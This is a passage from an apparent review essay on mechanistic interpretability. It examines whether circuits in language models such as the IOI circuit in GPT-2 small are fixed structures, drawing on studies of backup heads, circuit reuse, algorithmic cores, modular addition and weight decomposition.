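They tested the method on the IOI circuit, where removing the three name movers cut the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of the eight known backup heads nearly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. When the method ranked all the remaining heads, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. The new method's figure dropped to about 40 per cent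 when they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the backups were responding to the loss of the name movers in particular.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backup heads' response affected the logit difference. When they removed the name movers and held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The backups' direct contribution had grown by 1.11, so other components apparently made up for about half of the loss of that growth. In a separate test, they fixed the normalisation scale at its value in the intact model. The backups still kept about 80 per cent of their growth in importance, so rescaling cannot be the main reason they appear.

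The word "backup" still covers heads that behave differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Head 9.0's output cannot depend on the name movers, because two of them are in its own layer and the third is in the next. Head 10.2's effect, by contrast, rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were ablated, and head 11.2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Wang and colleagues' threshold for backup heads did not require a head's effect to have grown after the ablation.

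Combined interventions can also reveal opposition between a circuit and the rest of the model. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but when they ablated all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. Those heads help when the circuit is present and push towards the wrong name when it is absent, so no single number describes their contribution in both cases.

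Researchers cannot test every combination of heads. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, and researchers had to remove three heads at once to expose the IOI backups. Gong and colleagues avoid this search by starting from a set of heads already known to be important, which leaves 141 to test. Their method will miss backups for any component outside that set. The method was also weaker outside the original example. Its scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests on other prompts and groups of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads it chose completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they beat the next most active heads of the same type in only five.

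### What compensation means for the two views

Self-repair is compatible with the fixed-structure view, because the weights determine what a backup head does when a name mover is missing, just as they determine what the name mover does when present. The link that Ahmad and colleagues found between compensation and the alignment of weights supports this. But a circuit found by ablating one component at a time does not capture that structure. In the backup example at the start of this section, ablating each head alone gives an effect of 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Adding these predicts that removing both will have an effect of 1, when the actual effect is 3.

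The local-summary view predicts that failure, since single ablations gave no grounds for predictions about double ones. A slightly longer description does better. "The first head adds 3, and the second adds 2 when the first is missing" predicts every result for the backup, and a similar sentence does so for the counterweight. A defender of fixed structure therefore has to replace a list of important parts with an account of how each part responds to the others. For the IOI circuit, that account would also have to cover other kinds of text. Rushing and Nanda report that some "backup" heads move names in such text without any ablation, so their role as backups is specific to the IOI task.

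*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes the hydra effect to overdetermination, where several pathways are each enough to produce a behaviour, and recommends more targeted interventions to separate them. This explanation fits backups better than counterweights. A counterweight restores part of the output when it stops subtracting from it, but it can't produce the answer on its own. Counting every case of self-repair as redundancy would therefore overstate how many independent mechanisms a model has.

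McGrath and colleagues ask which component is responsible for an answer when one produces it and another would have compensated for its loss. In the backup example, an explanation of a normal run should name only the first head, because the second did nothing. Disabling the behaviour, however, requires removing both heads, since removing just the first leaves 3 of the original 4 units.

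## What stays the same at a coarser level of description

Two circuits with different edges may still carry out the same procedure, so a defender of the fixed-structure view could concede that the edges vary and claim instead that the procedure is fixed. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) explains a relevant distinction from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and the same functional architecture. The claim that an algorithm persists while its parts change falls between weak and strong equivalence, and its strength depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm.

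### The same roles in different heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits in Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training, using checkpoints (copies of the weights saved along the way). In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Head 5.9, which promotes the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, lost that behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 gained more of it. The model's performance stayed stable throughout.

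To test whether the algorithm had changed too, they identified the IOI circuit at the end of training and divided it into three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads pass this information to the name movers, and the name movers and copy-suppression heads, the counterpart of GPT-2 small's negative name movers, set the logits. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the relevant heads by the effect of ablating everything that could influence the same receivers. For example, if ablating all the heads that feed the name movers lowers the logit difference by 2, and ablating only the S-inhibition heads lowers it by 1.2, the score is 60 per cent. Scores were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. They did not shift dramatically at any checkpoint tested, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

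So heads with the expected roles continued to account for much of the behaviour, even when different heads had those roles. But Tigges and colleagues selected the heads at each checkpoint by testing whether they fitted the roles, and did not compare the algorithm with an alternative. With a score of 60 per cent, another process could account for the rest. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

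The result bears only indirectly on the two views. The fixed-structure view concerns one set of weights, and every checkpoint is a different network, so a change in which heads implement the algorithm during training is not evidence against that view. The algorithm's persistence also doesn't show that two search methods would agree at any one checkpoint.

### Heads shared by two tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the circuits for two tasks in the same model, GPT-2 Medium, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. One task is IOI. The other, Colored Objects, lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Of the 32 heads that appeared in either circuit, 25 (78 per cent) appeared in both. Two random sets of heads of the same sizes would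 have about two heads in common.

On both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads later copy a word from the prompt to the output. The circuits differ in the middle, where three inhibition heads steer the movers away from the repeated name on IOI, and three "content gatherer" heads steer them towards the right colour on Colored Objects. The content gatherers rely on attention from the end of the prompt to the words of the question. When Merullo and colleagues blocked that attention, accuracy fell from 49.6 to 35 per cent, about what guessing among three colours would give.

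The inhibition heads were also active on Colored Objects, but they spread their attention over all the colours and did not help. When the researchers forced these heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. The gain alone is weak evidence, because the researchers had to know the answer to choose where the heads attended, and the negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to.

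The mover heads provide better evidence. The researchers did not alter these heads directly, yet they attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the logits roughly tripled. The account of the IOI circuit predicts both changes, so the link between inhibition heads and mover heads holds on very different inputs, even though the model does not use it effectively there.

Hu and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that an explanation may hold at the level of the algorithm while its components change. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, by Li and Subramani, raises a difficulty for this interpretation, which is that two circuits may share a component because the model needs it for almost everything it does, rather than because the tasks use the same algorithm. Merullo and colleagues had a partial answer, since the published Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 small has essentially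 no heads in common with the IOI circuit. But they did not test whether ablating the 25 shared heads would harm an unrelated task as much.

### Six tasks and five models

Li and Subramani ran that kind of test on a larger scale, using five models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard sets of a school science exam called ARC. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10 per cent of nodes with the highest EAP-IG scores as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of nodes that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits.

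They measured consistency as reuse, the share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. If 21 of the 24 nodes in a prompt's circuit are in the task's circuit, reuse is 88 per cent. They measured specificity as how much more ablating a task's own circuit lowers performance on that task than ablating another task's circuit does. They ran the analysis with whole heads and MLP blocks as nodes, then again with individual MLP neurons. They also repeated it with a second method, relevance patching (RelP), which replaces EAP-IG's averaged gradient with one computed under modified rules for passing credit back through the network.

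| Nodes | Method | Median reuse | Extra damage to own task, zero ablation | Extra damage to own task, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The same components recur across prompts, but ablating the addition circuit harms performance on science questions about as much as ablating the science circuit does. Neurons rarely recur, but those that do matter much more for their own task than for others. Although the circuits themselves are not robust, this contrast between components and neurons is one of the more robust findings about them, because it holds when the ablation or the search method changes.

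The component circuits depended more on the method than on the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, whereas pairs of EAP-IG circuits for different tasks averaged 0.56. One possible reason is that RelP did poorly at this level. Ablating its component circuits removed only 11 per cent more of the model's original accuracy than ablating random components of the same types, compared with 56 per cent for EAP-IG. The methods also estimated the effects of patching in different directions, with RelP estimating the effect of restoring clean activations to a corrupted run.

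The two methods found mostly different neurons, and their circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.16. Poor circuits cannot explain this disagreement, because both contained neurons that mattered and did almost exactly the same extra damage, 49 and 50 per cent.

### What the component circuits contain

The figure of 0.7 points is less surprising given that the circuits contain most of each model's MLP blocks. Depending on the task, an average prompt's EAP-IG circuit included 20 to 24 of the 26 blocks in Gemma-2-2B, 17 to 28 of the 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, and 30 to 35 of the 36 in Qwen3-4B. A model with that many blocks ablated will do badly at almost anything. In one Gemma model, IOI and Boolean logic had identical circuits, so comparing them could not have shown a difference.

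A circuit with 24 of Gemma's 26 MLP blocks leaves only two outside it, too few to form a random control set with the same mix of component types. The 56 per cent figure may therefore overstate how much the selected components matter.

A second experiment avoids some of these problems. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani ablated only the components in one task's circuit that were not in the other's. If the shared MLP blocks had been masking the effects of task-specific components, ablating those components should have harmed their own task most. For five of the six tasks, it harmed other tasks as much or more. The exception was addition, which lost 95 per cent of its accuracy when its components were ablated, while the other tasks lost an average of 25 per cent.

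In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, 14 of them MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which many heads do when they contribute nothing. Another, head 15.18, directed 34 per cent of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47 per cent to the truth values in Boolean logic and 47 per cent to the names in IOI prompts. It seems to have a general role, something like collecting the important words, so we would learn little about any one task by describing it.

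The MLP result shows how circuits can overlap heavily without sharing an algorithm. It does not directly overturn the 78 per cent overlap reported by Merullo and colleagues, because they counted only attention heads and let the MLP blocks recompute their outputs.

### Circuits built from learned features

Neurons may be the wrong small unit, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are used to look for better units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to express each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Researchers often interpret these directions, called features, as the concepts the model uses. They might hope that features are as specific as neurons and as consistent as heads.

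Li and Subramani measured reuse in Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 features in each of its 26 layers. Mean reuse was 17.3 per cent for features and 9.4 per cent for neurons, and most of the difference came from the addition task. Reuse for component circuits was at least 91 per cent on every task. Features were about as specific as neurons. Feature circuits were about ten times smaller than neuron circuits, with an average of 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons, so they offer a shorter description. Autoencoders with four times as many features gave similar or slightly lower reuse on the three tasks tested.

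The IOI results may explain why reuse is so low. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100 per cent, but ablating each prompt's own most important features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

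But we should expect low reuse among neurons or features if some features stand for particular names. A feature for "Mary" cannot matter on a prompt about Tom and Anna, even if the model handles both prompts by the same procedure. The same is true of addition problems with different digits. Low reuse is therefore weak evidence that the procedure changes. Measuring reuse across prompts that keep the names and change only the wording would help distinguish a change of content from a change of procedure.

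Feature circuits have an additional source of instability because their features come from a trained autoencoder. Hu and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that individual features can differ between independently trained autoencoders while the subspaces they span remain reproducible. Two researchers who train separate autoencoders could therefore describe a circuit with different features and still agree about the model.

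### Must a stable circuit be uninformative?

Together, these results make it harder to view circuits as fixed structure, because the components that recur may reveal little about how the model does a particular task, and the neurons and features specific to that task may not recur. Li and Subramani suggest that researchers might have to redefine a circuit as a "soft" or "fuzzy" subgraph that varies across inputs.

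The dilemma partly depends on how they built the circuits. They selected the top nodes for each prompt separately and then looked for agreement. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2025) instead searched for one set of activations that would work on every example of a task. The researchers trained a small model with 58 million parameters to edit strings in ten ways, such as copying, reversing, or swapping the first and last symbols, and learned a mask over individual activations for each operation. The circuits kept 13 to 39 per cent of the activations. Those for operations on a single string produced exactly the right answer on 86 to 99 per cent of test examples.

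These circuits also seemed specific. Most pairs had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30, compared with about 0.08 for random circuits with 15 per cent of the activations. The copy circuit matched the full model fairly well on swapping when every output symbol counted, scoring 0.64 out of 1. But it kept copying when the prompt asked for a swap, so it scored 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different symbols.

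The replacement values may explain some of the copy circuit's specificity, so this result may not fully resolve the dilemma. Mondorf and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over copying prompts, and kept those averages when they tested the circuit on swapping. Every copying prompt contains the instruction to copy, so the averages may have carried that instruction. Mondorf and colleagues also report finding notably different nodes with mean ablation than with zero ablation. Testing the copy circuit with averages taken over all ten operations would show how much of its specificity comes from the circuit itself.

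### When two networks use the same algorithm

If neither components nor neurons give a description that is both stable and informative, the algorithm might. The danger is that a loose enough description will fit anything. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva give a measure of this looseness. For a description A, let

κ(A) = the largest distance d(F, F′) between any two networks F and F′ that implement A,

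where d compares the networks' internal values. If A lists every weight, only one network fits and κ is zero. If A says only that the network gives the right answers, every network that solves the task fits, and κ is as large as it can be. A coarser description survives more changes because it rules out less.

A claim that a network implements a particular algorithm can fail only if it rules out some other algorithm for the same task. Two algorithms count as different if the same change to an intermediate step leads them to different answers. A network implements one rather than the other if its output matches that algorithm's predictions where the two disagree. Researchers also have to restrict in advance how they match steps to activations, because Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted match can fit any algorithm to almost any network that solves the task.

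By this standard, "detect a repeated word and use it to decide what to copy" covers two algorithms in GPT-2 Medium. The IOI and Colored Objects tasks share many heads and a final copying step, but the repetition signal has opposite effects in the two tasks. If a researcher moved the signal from one item to another, the mover heads should attend less to the newly marked name on IOI, but more to the colour of the newly marked object on Colored Objects.

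A model can do the IOI task by raising the logit of "Mary" through name movers or by lowering the logit of "John" through copy suppression. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models do both, and that only the name movers use the signal from the S-inhibition heads. Reversing that signal should therefore change the answer in a model that relies on name movers, but not in one that relies on copy suppression. In GPT-2 small, copy suppression works against the right answer. Whether GPT-2 and Pythia have "the same" IOI algorithm depends on whether the description includes how the repeated name ends up with the lower logit.

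Sun and Toneva tried to settle such questions without first describing the algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They check whether a model's activations are closer to its own variant's or to the other model's. The score is 0 if its own variant is always closer and 1 if each is closer half the time.

The method was checked on transformers built by hand to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four versions sorted the list first, and two looked for duplicates by counting. The sorting versions had an average score of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting versions. The studies of IOI during training lacked this kind of control, which includes networks known to use a different algorithm.

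For IOI, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 between families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Earlier studies had already reported that the two families use different circuits, and Sun and Toneva take the low score as a sign that their method can detect such differences. But models in one family also share training data and much of their design, so their activations could be alike for reasons unrelated to IOI. Within GPT-2, labelling parts of speech and predicting the next word of ordinary text scored 0.48 with each other, higher than two ways of sorting did, so part of the score probably reflects the model rather than the algorithm.

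### A common core in six models

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for stability at a coarse level. Schiffman looks for a small subspace of a layer's activations, which he calls a core. A core is sufficient if the model still does the task when only that subspace remains, and necessary if removing it reduces performance to near chance. He finds cores by combining measurements of which directions vary across inputs and which affect the output.

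He first trained three one-layer transformers, from different random starting weights, to predict a sequence in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The trained weights were almost unrelated, but in each model three of the 64 dimensions were both necessary and sufficient. The three models' cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, yet a change of coordinates matched them with a correlation near 0.99. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) raises the same concern about real models and argues that researchers should check a circuit across several random starts before treating it as a definitive account of anything beyond one model.

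Schiffman then studied IOI in six language models, from GPT-2 small to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. A core at the end of the prompt was sufficient but not necessary, so a single site was not enough. Two cores, one at the repeated name and one at the end of the prompt, worked better, with between 16 and 143 dimensions in total. Removing both brought performance close to chance, and reversing either one made the models choose the wrong name. Schiffman also fitted a linear map from the first core to the second in one model and translated it into the coordinates of another, the target model. When Schiffman changed the target model's first core, the translated map predicted on average 60 per cent of the second core's response. The target model's own map predicted 77 per cent, and a map translated with shuffled data predicted none.

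These results hold across model families, sizes and training data, which no list of heads has done. But some of the agreement follows from the task. Any model that solves IOI has to register which name occurs twice and make that information available at the end of the prompt. Reliably reversing the first core required changing the representation of the name as well as the signal for the answer, so the intervention may amount to replacing "John" with "Mary", which would change the answer of any correct algorithm. Neither the small size of the cores nor the success of a linear map follows from the task, so both are discoveries about the models, but they do not establish how the heads compute the result.

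In Schiffman's own results on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, three networks all learned to add by rotation but used different sets of rotation speeds. With continued training under weight decay, a penalty on large weights, their cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50 as the networks added more redundant rotations. Any account that named the rotations would have gone out of date, but it remained true that the networks added by rotating.

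The most important test of the fixed-structure view compares circuits within one model. A coarser description supports this view if circuits with different edges respond alike when researchers change an intermediate step. Pythia's copying circuits, which share the same kinds of heads, may pass. The three-edge IOI circuit in GPT-2 small would probably fail. It has no edge through which the S-inhibition heads could affect its answer, so reversing their signal should do nothing, whereas in the 26-head circuit it should turn the name movers towards "John". Although both circuits do the task and came from the same weights, they cannot be two versions of one algorithm.

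## Circuits read from the weights or built in by design

If a circuit is a fixed part of a model, researchers should be able to find it without the perturbation that first revealed it. In a few cases they know the circuit beforehand because they built it into the model. In others they have found structure in the trained weights, or trained a model to be simple enough that they can read its connections.

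### Circuits known in advance

A compiled model comes with the program that produced its weights. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) used two compiled models to check three strict tests, then applied the tests to four circuits previously found in trained transformers.

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit preserves the full model's behaviour. If it does, each should have a roughly even chance of scoring higher on a random prompt. The independence test checks whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit. If it is, the score of what remains after researchers remove the circuit should carry no information about the intact model's score. For the minimality test, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured how much the score changed when they removed one of the added edges. Removing any edge of the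 original circuit should change the score more than 90 per cent of those removals do.

| Circuit | Where it comes from | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of "x" in a string | Compiled model | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversing a sequence | Compiled model | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (copying repeated text) | Small trained transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
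| Completing Python documentation | Small trained transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts only whether the circuit or the model scores higher on each prompt. A circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would therefore fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

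The GPT-2 circuits failed all three tests, but they are not arbitrary, because both were more faithful than random circuits 90 per cent as large as the whole model. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges and a fifth of the IOI circuit's with little effect on faithfulness, so some of the failure comes from how researchers chose the edges rather than from the model.

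The measure of localisation also depended on the type of ablation. With resample ablation, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, but this odd result disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

Known circuits are most useful for testing search methods, since a method that misses one has made a mistake. But the right answer can still depend on the ablation, as it did for the program that computes the proportion of "x". The compiler also creates the clean boundary around a compiled circuit. The small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained on two known rules are a more realistic standard, because their weights came from training.

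### An algorithm visible in the weights

The best example of a circuit read from trained weights comes from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how small transformers do this task. They were studying grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples later appears to learn the general rule suddenly. They confirmed the algorithm by analysing weights and activations and by ablation.

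The network first places each number a on a circle. For numbers that wrap around at n, the coordinates are

E(a) = [cos(2πfa/n), sin(2πfa/n)],

where f is a frequency that sets how fast the point moves around the circle as a increases. The network uses several frequencies at once. As *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out, it then combines the points for a and b into the point for a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a logit made up of terms of the form cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n), which all reach their maximum when c is correct.

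Researchers can see the waves in this algorithm by applying a Fourier transform to the weights, without ablating anything. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that the waves appear in every training run, whatever the random starting weights, and that each neuron uses a single frequency.

But the waves alone do not reveal which algorithm the network runs. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the algorithm above the Clock, and reports that very similar networks often prefer another one, the Pizza. Networks switch sharply between the two as their width and the strength of their attention vary. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) gives the formulas that separate them. The Clock has to multiply coordinates to get the angle for a + b, whereas the Pizza simply adds the two points:

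E(a) + E(b) = 2cos(πf(a − b)/n) × [cos(πf(a + b)/n), sin(πf(a + b)/n)].

The sum points halfway between the two numbers. For 8 and 6 on the 12-hour clock, with f = 1, it points to 7, and doubling that angle gives the answer, 2. The length of the sum depends on how far apart the numbers are. It is 1.73 for 8 and 6, but 0 for 8 and 2, which lie on opposite sides of the circle, so the network needs other frequencies to add that pair.

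Both algorithms start from the same kind of embedding, so reading the embedding weights alone could not distinguish them. The usual tests instead measure how the network responds to inputs. One checks whether the output depends on the distance between a and b, and another checks whether the network is equally sensitive to small changes in the two embeddings.

Clock and Pizza networks share a coarser description. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders after several divisions. Each group of neurons responds to numbers at roughly even intervals. In a network that adds modulo 59, for example, neurons with frequency 15 respond to numbers about four apart, since 59/15 is about 3.93. One group therefore leaves many possible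 answers, and the groups together identify the right one.

*The Clock and the Pizza* also reports that a single network often runs several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel. This complicates the view that circuits are fixed structure, because a circuit containing some of the copies might do as well as one containing others.

Modular addition is unusually easy to analyse this way. A network that adds modulo 59 has only 3,481 possible pairs of inputs, so researchers can check them all rather than a sample. They also have a reason, from the mathematics of the task, to look for waves. Nobody has a comparable guide to what the weights of GPT-2 small should look like if it identifies the indirect object of a sentence.

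### Why ordinary models are harder to read

Language models probably represent more features in each layer than the layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory. The features' directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so some overlap, and a reading of one feature picks up traces of others.

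A network can tolerate this if few features are active at once. Suppose a single number h stores two features, each of which is zero or positive:

h = f₁ − f₂.

h is positive when only the first feature is active and negative when only the second is. A later neuron that ignores negative values can read f₁ correctly, and another that ignores positive values can read f₂ after a change of sign. If both features equal 1, h is 0 and the network reads neither. The scheme works only because the two features rarely occur together, a fact about the inputs that does not appear in the formula.

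Superposition explains why a connection can look clear on one prompt and be hard to find in general. Suppose a later feature reads from 1,001 earlier ones. The one that matters has a weight of 1, and the other thousand have weights of 0.05 or −0.05 only because their directions overlap. If 20 of the thousand are active on a prompt, each at strength 1, their contributions partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.2. A graph of this prompt shows one strong connection and 20 weak ones. A list of the connections that apply to every prompt contains a thousand spurious entries, and a genuine connection with a weight of 0.05 would look just like them.

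Researchers have run into this problem with attribution graphs, which show how much each feature contributed to others on a single prompt. Many of these graphs use features from transcoders, separate networks trained to imitate a model's MLP blocks using features that are rarely active. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, note that one such method has produced graphs of various behaviours in commercial models. However, its "global weights", the connections between features that hold for all prompts, are so noisy that researchers have to trace each prompt separately to get a clean circuit.

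An attribution graph for a single prompt is therefore a local summary by design, and it is incomplete even for that prompt. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that such a graph shows how strongly one node influenced another but not the function that connects them, so nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

### Splitting the weights into parts

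Bushnaq and colleagues try to find connections that hold across prompts by decomposing the weights instead of the activations. A weight matrix has no marked boundary between one mechanism and the next, so their method learns where to divide it. It writes each matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each piece reads the activation along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token, giving it a value g from 0 (not needed) to 1 (essential). The method then ablates the pieces by multiplying each one by a number between g and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays intact, while a piece with g = 0 may be kept whole, removed or partly reduced.

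Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

- the change in the model's output under the most damaging ablations that an automated search can find
- the change in its output under random ablations
- the importance values, so that each token needs few pieces
- a penalty on pieces that are important very often, which encourages the method to separate unrelated functions
- the size of the remainder Δ.

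The search for damaging ablations is the main addition to a 2025 predecessor, stochastic parameter decomposition, which used only random ones. Requiring the output to hold under every permitted combination of ablations is stricter than requiring it to hold when all the unimportant pieces are removed at once. If two pieces cancel each other, removing both leaves the output unchanged, so an ordinary faithfulness test could discard them. Bushnaq and colleagues' test counts both as important, because removing either one alone changes the output. It would therefore keep the kind of offsetting piece that complicates single ablations.

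The strict condition also rules out the trivial solution of creating a separate piece for each training example that reproduces the right output on that example only. Such pieces would fit the data perfectly, but they would not show how the model works.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. The table shows how well the model predicted new text when they kept different sets of pieces and left out the rest. The last column shows what share of its original training the model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

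| What remains | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the rest randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

Keeping only the important pieces therefore loses much of what the model learned. The decomposition was also fragile under deliberate attack. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging ablation, and 40.2 after 320 steps. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces evidently matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues think a decomposition can be useful without surviving every attack, because an extensive search can exploit random noise in parts of the model that normally do almost nothing. They suggest basing the required robustness on the ablations and inputs researchers are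 likely to use.

The method was less sensitive than transcoders to ordinary changes of condition. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all the MLP blocks with transcoders trained on the original model's activations, the loss rose by as little as 0.18 if each transcoder still received those activations, but by 2.9 to 3.5 if each received the imperfect output of the ones before it. The pieces of the weights raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in both cases, and also when only one block was replaced at a time. By the standard of invariance, the pieces are therefore a better candidate for fixed structure, even though the transcoders did better when the test matched their training.

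The pieces also give reason to doubt that the usual components, such as attention heads, are the right units for circuits. In attention layers, most pieces spanned several heads, and one behaviour, such as attending to the previous token, could involve many heads at once. If the model works this way, a circuit that lists whole heads divides it in the wrong places, and some disagreements between circuits may come from describing a distributed mechanism in terms of whole heads.

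Bushnaq and colleagues found that the method produces different pieces when it is run from different random starts. They matched each piece to the most similar one in another run. The directions that the pieces read had an average cosine similarity of 0.52, and those they wrote 0.48. This is far more agreement than chance would produce, as the figure before training was 0.13. They suspect that there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components" that all describe the model faithfully.

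The decomposition also depends on which data and intervention the researchers choose. The importance values come from training text, so a decomposition trained on narrower text would recover only the pieces relevant to that text. Deleting a piece of the weights is also a particular intervention, although it avoids the need to choose a replacement activation, as Bushnaq and colleagues say. In the toy network that adds a constant h₁ to h₂, deleting the weights that produce h₁ would change the answers. The method would therefore count those weights as important, as zero ablation does and resample ablation does not.

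### Training models to have few connections

Models can also be trained to have simpler circuits. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This leaves each neuron with few connections, which makes it harder for one concept to be spread over many neurons.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing bracket. For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few nodes as possible and fixed the rest at their average values over the training data. At the same task performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the otherwise intact model severely damaged its performance on the task.

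One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and nine edges. A node can be a single neuron, and each edge is a single weight. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string, where it determines the answer. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which belong to this circuit. With so few connections to check, Gao and colleagues think they could have understood the circuit without any data from the task.

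They are less hopeful about a circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested, whose parts have about 1,500 connections. But their account of it led to two predictions that held in the complete model, without any ablation. The model estimates depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should cause errors, as should a very long list, which dilutes the signal. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, which hints that they use a similar average.

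Circuits found in models with sparse weights still depended on the intervention. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable is a string or a set. Gao and colleagues found that activation patching left out the part of the circuit that copies the variable's name, because the name was the same in both prompts of each pair, while mean ablation kept that part. They also found it much harder to get good results when they replaced the supposedly irrelevant nodes with values drawn from other text instead of averages, and they do not consider their circuits fully faithful.

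*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models have a recognisable role, which is not true of ordinary models. Even a weight with a clear role can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

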